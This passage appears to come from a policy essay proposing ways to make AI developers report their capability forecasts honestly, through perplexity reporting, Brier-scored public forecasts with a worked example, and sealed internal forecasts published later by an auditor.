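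Perplexity would be more useful as one of several figures that developers had to report, together with independent tests of finished models. An outside body would need to choose the text used to measure it and keep that text secret. The figures would still help rivals, since anyone who could estimate how much computing a developer had used could work out how efficient its methods were. A competitor could also see how far behind it was, which might make it hurry.

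### Scoring developers' forecasts

None of these measures shows whether a developer believes its own forecasts. Scoring forecasts publicly could give developers a reason to be honest. Each January, the main developers and a group of independent forecasters would give probabilities for the same list of events, such as an AI model reaching a certain benchmark score by December.

One common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the probability and the result, counting an event that happens as 1 and one that doesn't as 0. Lower scores are better. Suppose a developer privately thinks that an event has an 80% chance of happening. If it says so, its expected score is:

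0.8 × (1 − 0.8)² + 0.2 × (0.8)² = 0.16

If the developer says 30% instead, its expected score is 0.41. Giving its honest estimate yields the best expected score, whether it is tempted to go higher or lower. Comparing its scores with the independent forecasters' would show whether the developer's misses were unusual or everyone had been surprised.

A developer may care more about avoiding regulation or raising money than about a good forecast score, in which case it would still slant its answers. It could also make a low forecast come true by delaying a release. The questions should therefore cover what developers' internal models can do, and an auditor should check the answers. Scoring would then counter low forecasts directly and make delays less useful, but it would not stop a developer from previewing only its best results.

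Public forecasts might also reveal a developer's plans to its rivals, and the developer's lawyers might advise against publishing them. Sealed forecasts would avoid much of this. Each developer would deposit its internal forecasts with an auditor, who would publish them a year or two later beside the company's public statements from the same time. Readers could then see how far the two had differed, and rivals would learn little they could use. The delay would make the forecasts useless as a warning about the next model. A developer could also write its internal forecasts with the auditor in mind, so auditors would need to compare them with the budgets and staffing plans the company actually used.
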